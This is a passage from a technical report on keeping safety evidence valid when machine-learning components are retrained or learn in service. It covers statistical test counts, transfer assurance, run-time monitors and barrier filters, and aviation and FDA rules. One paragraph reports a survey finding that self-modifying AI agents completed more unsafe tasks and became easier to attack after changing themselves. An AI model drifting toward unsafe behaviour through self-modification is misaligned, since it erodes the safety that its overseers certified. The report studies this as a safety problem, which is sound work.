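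Engineers could also write down what would make the reasoning fail and monitor for it. The underwater vehicle's three sensors measure the same thing, so the software could compare their readings and reopen the claim about accuracy when they disagreed. That would detect growth on one sensor, but probably not growth that affected all three equally.

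## What evidence survives when a model is retrained

ENTRUST can calculate fresh evidence after a change, but for a retrained neural network most of the evidence has to come from tests.

Claims of high reliability need a lot of tests. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of passing n independent trials in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

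(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A single failure would raise the required number of trials to about 47,000. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent, which consecutive video frames are not.

If the developers then retrain the component, it is unclear how many of the 30,000 trials still count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, which would mean restarting the count from zero. It argues that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine learning because nobody can explain well enough what changed.

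Some components can be retested quickly after retraining. If each trial is a labelled image, the developers can run the new network on the same 30,000 images overnight. The old results don't apply to the new network, but the images and labels can be reused. If each trial is a taxi run, the network's steering affects what the camera records next, so the team can't replay a recording and has to taxi again. Images also become weaker evidence with reuse, because developers who keep choosing models by their scores on the same images gradually fit the models to those images.

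### The York proposal

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposed carrying over part of the safety case. The idea came from transfer learning, in which developers keep, or "freeze", some layers of a trained network and retrain the rest.

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument. Current practice would be to repeat all six after retraining.

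One of the York examples is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. The safety case records this as context, and the developers use it to derive a monitor that detects other voices. If an alarm leads them to retrain the model rather than restrict its use, they plan the retraining together with the new assurance work, so that a limited change to the model needs only limited reassessment.

Picardi and colleagues do not go through the six stages one by one. The table applies their reasoning to a decision to add children's voices:

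| AMLAS stage | Carry over | Examine again |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The recogniser's role in the system | Hazards that arise only with children |
| Requirements | Error limits for adults | Error limits for children |
| Data | Records of how the team collected and labelled adult voices | The new recordings and labels |
| Learning | Reasons for choosing this type of network | Which layers to freeze, and how to train the others |
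| Verification | The adult test recordings | All results, for adults and children |
| Deployment | Checks on unchanged hardware | Tests on the device, and the voice monitor |

The argument for carrying something over is that it has not changed. This argument works well for the old recordings, whose labels are as accurate as before. It works less well for frozen layers, because the tests measured the output of the whole network. Even if the developers retrain only the last layer, that layer may combine the frozen layers' signals differently, and the network may start to misrecognize adults' speech.

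The AMLAS paper supports this stricter reading. In its main example, a network that detects stop signs, the developers compress the finished network to fit on the car's computer by storing its weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues would then rerun the verification on that computer. If rounding the weights requires new tests, retraining them must too. Transfer assurance can therefore save a lot of work on data, but most of the 30,000 trials would have to be repeated.

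No experiment supports the proposal, which covers only offline retraining in batches. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partially re-assuring a model that learns incrementally. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed continuous assurance throughout a system's life as future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local reassessment if the updated component still meets its guarantees to the rest of the system, but adds that researchers have yet to develop principled rules for this.

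In another York example, the surroundings change instead of the model. An object classifier is 87 per cent accurate and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours. If that accuracy applies to these objects, it misclassifies one about every 77 hours, or about every 38 hours if the objects become twice as common. York's monitor counts the classifier's predictions, so it would miss an increase in objects that the classifier overlooks.

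### Finding what the new model broke

A "negative flip" is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old model failed 20 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 15, all 15 may be new failures. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips are most likely when developers add new categories. Training that protects the old categories reduces flips, but the model may learn the new ones less well.

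Ideally, developers would rerun only the tests that an update could affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that established methods do this for ordinary software by tracing dependencies from the edited source code. Retraining may change every weight, so there is no single edit to trace. Developers could instead use an easily computed signal to decide where to run more demanding tests. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, found no signal that generally predicts which test results will flip. Developers who can rerun the full set of tests should do so.

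A release gate turns the results into a decision. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes one for agents built on language models. Each round of improvement produces one candidate to replace the single official version. Software counts the examples that went from pass to fail and from fail to pass, and the candidate is either promoted or discarded. Because these examples were also used to develop the agent, the gate can catch known regressions but gives no independent evidence about new cases. A gate that tolerates a few new failures each time may also let quality decline over many releases, which is a concern for regulators who approve changes in advance.

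*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a reusable safety argument for systems that keep changing. One claim in the argument is that the new version is as safe as the previous one, supported by regression tests, incident trends and records of who approved each release. An assessor who believes this claim but is not certain of it can use probability theory to work out how much of the old evidence still counts.

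### How much a belief in improvement is worth

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with one thought to be better. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, an assessor would start with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and update it with test results. Few assessors could defend a complete prior for one system, let alone for two related ones.

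Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 99 per cent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands". Many priors are consistent with these statements, and the calculation uses the one that gives the worst result. The answer therefore does not depend on beliefs that the assessor never held.

Suppose the assessor makes that statement about the old system and is also 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate in the worst case is:

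1 − (c − α)(1 − p) = 1 − (0.90 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.11

Here c is the confidence that the new system is no worse, α is the doubt about the old one, and p is the old system's limit. The result is so high because, if the belief in improvement is wrong, nothing the assessor has stated rules out a new system that fails every time. A few tests are enough to make that very unlikely:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 passes | 1,000 passes | 10,000 passes |
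|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The failure rate never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system is probably better than 0.001 and the new one probably no worse, and both statements allow for two systems with a failure rate of exactly 0.001. To go lower, the assessor needs reason to believe that the old system may have been much better. If the old system had a 50 per cent chance of having no faults, 10,000 passes would bring the 90 per cent case down to 0.000037. Engineers can sometimes justify that assumption for a simple protection system, but it would be hard to justify for a network that reads camera images.

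Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They want 95 per cent confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in 2013. Ordinary statistics would require 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million.

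If the company releases a new version after the car drives those 69 million miles, the number of miles the new version needs to drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. The middle column, calculated here from the same formula, shows how many miles the new version would need if the old one had never driven.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without old miles | New miles needed after 69 million old miles |
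|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million.) If there is no doubt, every old mile counts in full. With 1 per cent doubt, the 69 million old miles reduce the number of new miles needed by 60 million. With 20 per cent doubt, they reduce it by only 17 million, and the new version needs far more testing than the old one did.

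The same proportions apply to the component that must fail less than once in 10,000 uses. Given equally strong beliefs, the original model would need about 7,500 trials instead of 30,000. The retrained model would need about 2,100 new trials with 1 per cent doubt and about 19,300 with 20 per cent doubt.

A longer record for the old version can even increase the number of miles required of the new one. With 20 per cent doubt, ten billion old miles without a death would raise the requirement to about 258 million new miles. A record that good suggests the old version was exceptional, which makes the new one more likely to be worse. This effect comes from assuming the worst about everything the assessor did not specify, and direct evidence about the new version would reduce it.

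Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the shortcut gives 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands after 100,000 passes, while the worst case is 2.6. The gap arises because a system that is no worse could be better only where the old one was bad. It would then be mediocre, but could still pass a lot of tests. Adding a retrained network's passes to its predecessor's, as in Denney and Pai's method of counting, is the same shortcut.

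Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) reach a similar result in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their example is a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in summer. If there is 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same in this example, and they leave updates to future work.

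The hardest part is justifying the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it. They suggest it could come from fixing a known bug or adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system, but retraining does neither. An assessor who claimed 99 per cent confidence in a retrained network would need strong regression results, and getting those takes many of the trials that the confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

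Cautious deployment can also supply the missing evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which vehicles are deployed in stages. This limits the risk early on, while safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions.

### Learning while in use

All of this assumes periodic retraining, in which developers produce a fixed model, test it and decide whether to release it. A system that learns during operation has no fixed model to test. If a controller adjusted its weights after every ten runs, 30,000 runs would cover 3,000 versions of it, with ten runs each.

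One response is to limit how far retraining can change a model's weights and to certify every model within those limits. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give each weight in a network an interval. For each test example, their software calculates a bound on the worst output that any weights within the intervals could produce. It widens the intervals while keeping worst-case accuracy on the original task above a chosen minimum. If later learning pushes a weight outside its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest edge. The accuracy evidence therefore still applies after retraining, whatever data the system learns from.

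The guarantee applies only to the original task. If the speech recogniser learned this way, it would stay accurate for adults but might be useless for children. The limits can also prevent learning almost entirely. In one test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was only 0.20. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights could move, but a system in an unfamiliar environment would have no such sample.

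Rare failures are a further problem. The method adds a margin for the limited number of test examples, N:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 examples and β at 5 per cent, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. That is tolerable for a hate-speech filter, which was another of the test cases. To certify a failure rate of one in 10,000, the margin alone would require about 150 million examples. A sharper formula could bring this back to 30,000, but only if the worst-case calculation found no possible error on any of them. The calculation also becomes less precise as networks get deeper, and in the tests with larger networks only the last layer learned.

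*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within declared limits, such as changing only a few weights. An assessor could check the proof without seeing the model. On the language model GPT-2, the proof took about six minutes to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check. The limits apply to the weights, and a small change in weights can still have a large effect on behaviour.

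Another response is to let the model learn freely under run-time assurance. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) proposes a safety supervisor for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a safeguard might keep a vehicle's overall failure rate roughly constant. They call this a first approximation, because learning changes which failures the safeguard has to catch.

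Suppose a vehicle's network gives a dangerous command once in 100 runs and the supervisor catches 99 per cent of these commands, so a dangerous command gets past it in one run in 10,000. After further learning, the network gives a dangerous command only once in 200 runs, but these commands are of a less familiar kind and the supervisor catches only 95 per cent of them. A dangerous command now gets past it in one run in 4,000, which makes the vehicle two and a half times as dangerous even though the network has improved.

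*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents that learn from their own experience became less safe with every type of self-modification it examined, including changes to their model, memory and tools. One agent, SEAgent, completed 39.5 per cent of unsafe tasks in a test before modifying itself and 55.3 per cent afterwards. In other experiments, agents that had practised only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on later high-risk ones. The survey treats it as an open question whether such a system can preserve a safety property without human involvement.

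*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends retesting safety-critical behaviour after even a local change and keeping an earlier version that operators can restore. It also warns that a shared update can cause the same failure in many robots at once. For now, the safest arrangement is probably to let a copy of the model learn while a fixed version controls the vehicle, and to release the copy only after testing it. The vehicle then adapts more slowly, but the engineers have a specific model to test.

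## Aircraft certifiers and learning systems

Existing aviation rules assume that engineers finish a design, show that it is safe, and leave it unchanged until they have assessed the next change. A controller that keeps learning in flight breaks that assumption, but letting a copy of the model learn while a fixed version controls the vehicle would fit the rules fairly well.

A regulator might accept a structured argument as evidence but not one that changes in service. It might also accept an updated argument about a fixed network but refuse a network that learns in operation. Civil and military aviation differ on each of these points, so it helps to consider them separately.

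Current certification methods are hard to apply even to a neural network that no longer learns. Engineers of ordinary aviation software derive detailed requirements from what the aircraft must do, then trace each piece of code back to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that training breaks these links, because nobody can match thousands of weights to higher-level requirements. Engineers may also be unable to list the ways the network could misbehave, which they need to do for a conventional failure analysis.

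### The FAA's line between learned and learning AI

The agency first released the roadmap in August 2024, according to an FAA (2024) presentation. The roadmap calls a model "learned" if training ends before the model enters service, and "learning" if it keeps changing in operation. TaxiNet, the network on Boeing's taxiing aircraft, is learned AI by this definition, even if Boeing retrains it every month on the ground.

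The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers will need new methods to show compliance. The regulations require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures cause acceptably little harm. A company may record data in service and use it to train an improved version, but the FAA would require safety assurance for each new version.

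This limits how often a company can update a model. If assessing a version takes three months and the company handles one at a time, it can release at most four a year, however quickly new data arrive. The FAA recognises the problem and wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional" ways to assess a revision. That wording could allow a company to carry over part of a safety case, as the York proposal suggests, or to use probability calculations that give old tests partial credit, but the agency does not say how much old evidence it would accept.

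The FAA concludes that assurance for learning AI would have to cover the learning process itself or take place continuously in operation. It has deferred learning in service as a research topic, without ruling it out, and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

Learning systems are difficult to certify partly because the FAA relies on the designer to take responsibility for the design. It distinguishes the two types of AI by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. A company whose controller modifies itself in flight would be responsible for a version that none of its engineers had seen.

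The FAA is flexible about the form of the evidence. It defines safety assurance as all the activities and documents that give sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable, and an assurance case could plausibly provide that justification. The agency doubts that one guideline could specify the right evidence for every use of AI, so it uses project-specific issue papers with individual companies instead. An applicant could presumably offer a structured argument in that process, though the roadmap's principles do not call for one.

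Once a learned system is in service, the FAA would monitor it through the aircraft's existing continued operational safety programme. If the environment moved outside the range the developer had considered, the agency would handle the change as it does for conventional equipment. This covers much of what Hawkins and Ryan Conmy wanted from their monitors.

The FAA also mentions monitoring systems that could provide a "safety status" in real time, for use within an operation or by those overseeing it. These systems are the closest thing in the roadmap to the taxiing aircraft's assurance measure. The FAA lists them among possible uses of AI to improve safety and does not suggest that a change in the status would alter an approval.

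### How critical the learned part may be

Aviation engineers assign equipment a design assurance level (DAL) based on how much harm its failure could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major, D for minor, and E for those with no effect on safety. The FAA wants to gain experience with AI in less critical functions before allowing it in more critical ones.

EASA set firmer limits in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only for items below levels A and B. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels, only at level D. EASA says this is because there is little operating experience with its guidance and some of the methods applicants would need for the most critical uses are not ready.

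EASA also sorts applications by how much authority the system has:

| EASA level | Role of the system | A possible taxiing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person, who carries out the action | Shows a pilot the offset from the centreline |
| 2 | Can select and carry out actions under a person's full oversight | Steers while a pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Has full authority, with remote monitoring or none | Steers an aircraft with nobody on board |

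An aircraft's network could therefore be accurate enough and still fall outside the guidance because nobody was supervising it closely. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge). Comments were due by 12 August.

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA reports that it already applies the first two through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design with features that the ordinary rules do not cover. A company with a fixed, moderately critical network can therefore seek approval before general rules exist.

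EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for the rules. The proposal covers data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It addresses Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

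EASA is less explicit than the FAA about learning in service. The scope section of Issue 02 divides models by how they learn (from labelled data, from unlabelled data or by trial and reward, known as reinforcement learning) and does not mention models that keep learning after approval. The addition of reinforcement learning in Issue 03 does not by itself permit learning after approval, since a model can be trained this way and then stop learning before it enters service. Boeing's collision-avoidance network, for example, was trained by reinforcement learning but had stopped learning by the time it flew.

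EASA's requirements mostly suit a fixed model. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists verification, performance monitoring and configuration control among the elements of AI assurance. Configuration control means tracking which version is in use and approving changes to it. A network that adjusted its weights on every flight would need a new form of configuration control, perhaps one that approved a range of weights instead of a single set, as in the interval method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues.

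Monitoring in service is an established part of EASA's approach. Issue 02 calls for data recording, both to monitor the system's safety continuously and to help investigate accidents. The 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. An assurance case is one way to answer, and a dynamic one could show which claims a drift in the data affects. In both documents, EASA describes the evidence and controls it wants but does not ask for a continuously updated argument.

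### A draft standard for models that stay fixed

Regulators often accept compliance with an industry standard as a way of meeting their rules. For machine learning in aviation, the main candidate is ARP6983, also called ED-324. It comes from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe. The FAA plans to use industry standards where appropriate, and EASA follows this committee's work.

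The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's aviation standard excludes learning in service. It covers only "non-adaptive" models that learn from labelled data before deployment, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. The committee writing the standard describes preventing online learning as a way to reduce risk. A second edition is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but the presentation includes no commitment to cover models that adapt in operation.

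The first edition would also exclude Boeing's collision-avoidance network because of how it learned, even if the developer froze its weights.

The draft standard allows levels up to DAL C on aircraft, which matches EASA's limit for supervised learning. For air traffic software on the ground, it would allow software assurance level 2, but EASA's Issue 02 excludes levels 1 and 2. A supplier could therefore follow the standard correctly and still have a ground system that EASA would not initially accept.

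SAE International and EUROCAE also treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which fits badly with confidence figures. A qualified model may have open problem reports, which record known defects, but it cannot be partly qualified. If a model's assurance measure fell from 0.95 to 0.70 in rain, the aircraft could slow down in response, but the lower figure would not give the model a partial qualification.

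This is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Denney and colleagues hold that monitoring only has to confirm that a system still meets the standard it met when it was approved. On that view, qualification can stay a yes-or-no decision, and the figure is one thing that may lead people to reconsider it.

The standard is also late. The committee formed in 2019, and its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The page also lists a report on what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

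| | Structured argument | Updating from service data | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | No set form of evidence; details agreed project by project | Monitoring under existing safety programmes | Deferred as a research topic |
| EASA | Sets objectives and asks for evidence that applicants meet them | Recording and monitoring, with controlled changes | Not mentioned in the scope section of Issue 02 |
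| SAE and EUROCAE draft | Sets development objectives | A deployed model is either qualified or not | Excluded from the first edition |

### Changing the function behind a monitor

Run-time assurance seems to offer a way around these limits. If a trusted monitor keeps the aircraft safe whatever the learned component does, a developer might hope to change that component without seeking new approval.

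ASTM International, another standards organisation, standardised this design in F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. Engineers surround a complex function, such as a neural network, with parts they can assure by established methods: a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch that sets which function is in control. Collins's monitors for the taxiing aircraft follow the same principle.

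No aviation authority appears to have allowed developers to change the function without further approval. The FAA's statement about learned AI requires assurance for each new version and makes no exception for a model behind a monitor. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to a part that has an independent backup. EASA's Issue 02 does not allow such reductions among the items inside an "AI/ML constituent", the bounded package that contains the model and the ordinary software around it, so a monitor inside that package would not lower the network's assurance level. This restriction does not settle what a separate monitor outside the package could achieve.

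This caution is reasonable even when the monitor works perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recovery manoeuvre causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, perhaps because another aircraft is close behind. If the original network triggers a recovery on one flight in 100, recoveries cause an accident once in a million flights. If a retrained network triggers one on every tenth flight, they cause an accident once in 100,000 flights, a tenfold increase, even though the monitor has not changed or failed.

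A more realistic hope is that a good monitor reduces the work for each update. The developer would have to show that the new network does not trigger the monitor too often and still delivers its commands in time, but might not have to show that every command is safe. The FAA's call for proportional assessment seems compatible with this. How much work it saves depends on how much of the safety argument the monitor can support, and a study of military rules gives the most detailed answer.

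### A filter that changes commands as little as possible

US military aircraft have separate airworthiness criteria, set out in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined whether a neural network that controls an aircraft could meet them. They thought it impractical to verify a complex network directly, and harder still if the network kept learning in flight. Their solution was to place a filter between the network and the aircraft.

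The method is active set invariance filtering (ASIF). An ordinary monitor of the F3269 type takes control away from the network when danger approaches. An ASIF filter receives every command, passes on the safe ones and makes the smallest change that will render an unsafe one safe. In its usual form it solves this problem many times a second:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_network‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

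Here u_network is the network's command and u is the command the aircraft receives. The barrier function, h, is positive when the aircraft is inside a limit and zero at the limit. The constant α controls how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit.

A small drone is flying straight towards a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. We assume at first that it can change speed instantly. If h is the distance to the boundary, d, the condition becomes u ≤ αd, where u is the drone's speed towards the boundary. With α at 0.1 per second, the drone may fly at up to 20 metres per second when it is 200 metres away, so the filter would leave a command of 15 unchanged and reduce a command of 30 to 20. The limit falls to 10 metres per second at 100 metres and keeps falling as the drone gets closer, so the drone never crosses the boundary.

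Unlike a switch, the filter leaves the network in control of everything the limit does not affect, so the drone can continue its mission along the boundary. This would reduce the frequent fallbacks that DARPA complained about.

The safety argument works by induction. If the drone is safe now, and the filter always picks a command that keeps it safe until the next step, then it stays safe for as long as the filter is in control. The study matters for learning systems because this argument doesn't refer to the network's weights, so in principle it would still hold after any amount of retraining or learning in flight.

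Real drones need time to brake. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 100 metres to stop. A barrier function based on that figure would let it fly at full speed until it was 100 metres from the boundary. If a strong tailwind halved its braking, it would need 200 metres to stop and would cross the boundary at about 14 metres per second. The filter would fail to prevent this, despite solving its equations correctly, because its model overestimated the drone's braking.

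Limits can also conflict. When a drone is between a boundary and another aircraft, the filter may have no safe command to choose because none satisfies both limits. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require mathematical evidence that the filter can satisfy all the barrier functions together.

### The two criteria that needed an argument

The handbook's usual approach is to verify the controller and the vehicle, and conclude that the aircraft is safe. With a filter, engineers verify a simpler set of properties for the controller and the vehicle, plus the properties of the filter. They then need to explain why this evidence supports the same conclusion, and Rowanhill and colleagues wrote that explanation as an assurance argument in GSN.

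They looked at two of the handbook's sections, 14 and 15, and used arguments only where the ordinary methods of compliance would not work for a complex or learning network. That left two criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Problem for a neural network | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | Evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events | Nobody can check every command the network might give | Met in part |
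| 15.2.3 | Plan how to verify all the functions of the computer system | Complete verification of the control function is impractical | Met, with no limitation listed |

Criterion 14.3.3 was only partly met because the filter prevents only hazards that engineers have expressed as barrier functions. The filter keeps the drone inside the boundary, but does nothing if the network flies the drone in circles over a lake until the battery runs out. Engineers could add barriers for battery charge and other hazards, but they would still have to show that they had covered every hazard. For any hazard without a barrier, they would have to evaluate the network directly, and they had used a filter because that was impractical.

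Criterion 15.2.3 is easier because it concerns the plan for verification. The control function's main requirement is to keep the aircraft within its safety limits at all times, and engineers can test piece by piece whether the filter can do this. The verdict depends on that choice of requirement. If the control function also had to complete a mission, the filter would provide no evidence that the network could.

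The argument starts from the claim that the combined system is safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. Tests of representative situations give this claim some direct support, and the rest comes from claims that every command passes through the filter, that the filter finds a safe command in time, and that the barrier functions are correct. The claim about the barrier functions takes the most work to support, including models of the vehicle, limits on wind and other disturbances, simulations of unusual cases, and expert review.

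Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in their table add up to 54, plus one claim left for the developer to support. The largest category, with 11 items, is proofs and mathematical analysis. None of the categories is data from aircraft in service. The researchers recommend constantly updating the arguments as people discover flaws or new concerns, which might require new evidence. Engineers would therefore maintain the case by hand, and no monitor changes it during a flight.

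A dynamic case could catch a tailwind stronger than the assumed limit. The limits on disturbances are conditional evidence in DARPA's sense, so software could compare them with the wind the drone meets. If the wind exceeded them, the software could mark the claim about the barrier function as unsupported before the drone reached the boundary. The filter and this monitoring together would make a stronger case for a learning controller than either would alone.

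The study proposes a way to comply but does not report an approval. Its system is an abstract design not tied to a particular aircraft. One of the researchers worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, but they state that their views are not the official position of the Air Force, the Department of Defense or the US government. They ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. Those sections could be difficult for a filter to satisfy, since it changes the commands that determine how the aircraft handles.

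Structured arguments would not be new to military aviation. Rowanhill and colleagues note that British military aircraft already have safety cases, as does airspace in the European Union. They also cite 2017 work in which Dillsaver and colleagues argued that switching to a backup could satisfy the American handbook for a simple adaptive controller. Rowanhill and colleagues suggest that arguments like theirs might eventually go into an annex for unusual technologies, once specialists and regulators had vetted them.

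### Learning systems that have flown

Learning controllers have flown on piloted military jets. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adapted the flight controls in the air to compensate for simulated damage. This was learning AI in the FAA's terms because the controller changed in flight.

The software agents that flew the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, learned in simulation, and engineers changed them between flights. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 as part of a DARPA programme. In 2024 DARPA announced that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A civil manufacturer could expect to make changes far more slowly if it had to assure each version for passenger service.

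Both aircraft had pilots on board who could take over from the learned software. A test pilot watching for trouble is a very capable backup, but an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, and an airline could not put a test pilot on every flight. The flights alone do not show how much weight the approving bodies gave to the pilots, to limits on the manoeuvres or to tests of the software. They do show that learning systems can get permission for research flights, but that is a much weaker precedent than acceptance of a safety argument for regular service.

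The FAA accepts more risk in experimental aircraft than in scheduled passenger flights, and wants developers to gain experience there without providing the assurance that an airliner would need. Records from such flights could help with the problem that Rowanhill and colleagues left to analysis and simulation. They could show how often a filter intervenes as the network behind it changes, and whether the aircraft stays within the limits that the barrier functions assume.

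## Changes approved in advance for medical devices and under the EU AI Act

The FAA would assess each new version of a learned system before it enters service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can instead approve some updates in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later retrain the model, test it according to the plan and release it without a new submission.

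### What the FDA approves

A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a diagnostic model could easily affect both. Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a change needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised.

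The FDA had floated the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. It published draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance on 4 December 2024, and FDA (2025) dates the current version to August 2025. The guidance applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new types of device, and premarket approval for the riskiest. Unlike the statute, it is not binding. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

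- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

### A lung-scan classifier that has used its plan

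Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Specialists consider the result alongside other tests before deciding whether to do an invasive test such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised the device in 2024 and cleared a version with a change plan on 7 November 2025, just over four months after receiving the application.

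The FDA's public summary (2025) lists three permitted changes. Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as age, sex and breathing-test results, as long as the model still uses the scan. Each new version must meet the statistical standards that the original device met and be "non-inferior" to the version before it, meaning any loss of performance is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

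The summary does not give the margin, but a later study does: *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which describes the first update under the plan. The study dates the plan to the 2024 authorisation, but the FDA's summary shows that it came with the 2025 clearance. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If those data are missing, the device uses version 1.

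The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. They measured sensitivity on the 83 who had the disease and specificity on the 217 who did not.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in percentage points (95% range) | Largest loss allowed | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) | 10 points | 30% |
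| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) | 10 points | 80% |

Version 2 passed because the low ends of the ranges, −1.2 and −0.5, are well above −10. The improvement is less certain because the two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them, which could be luck.

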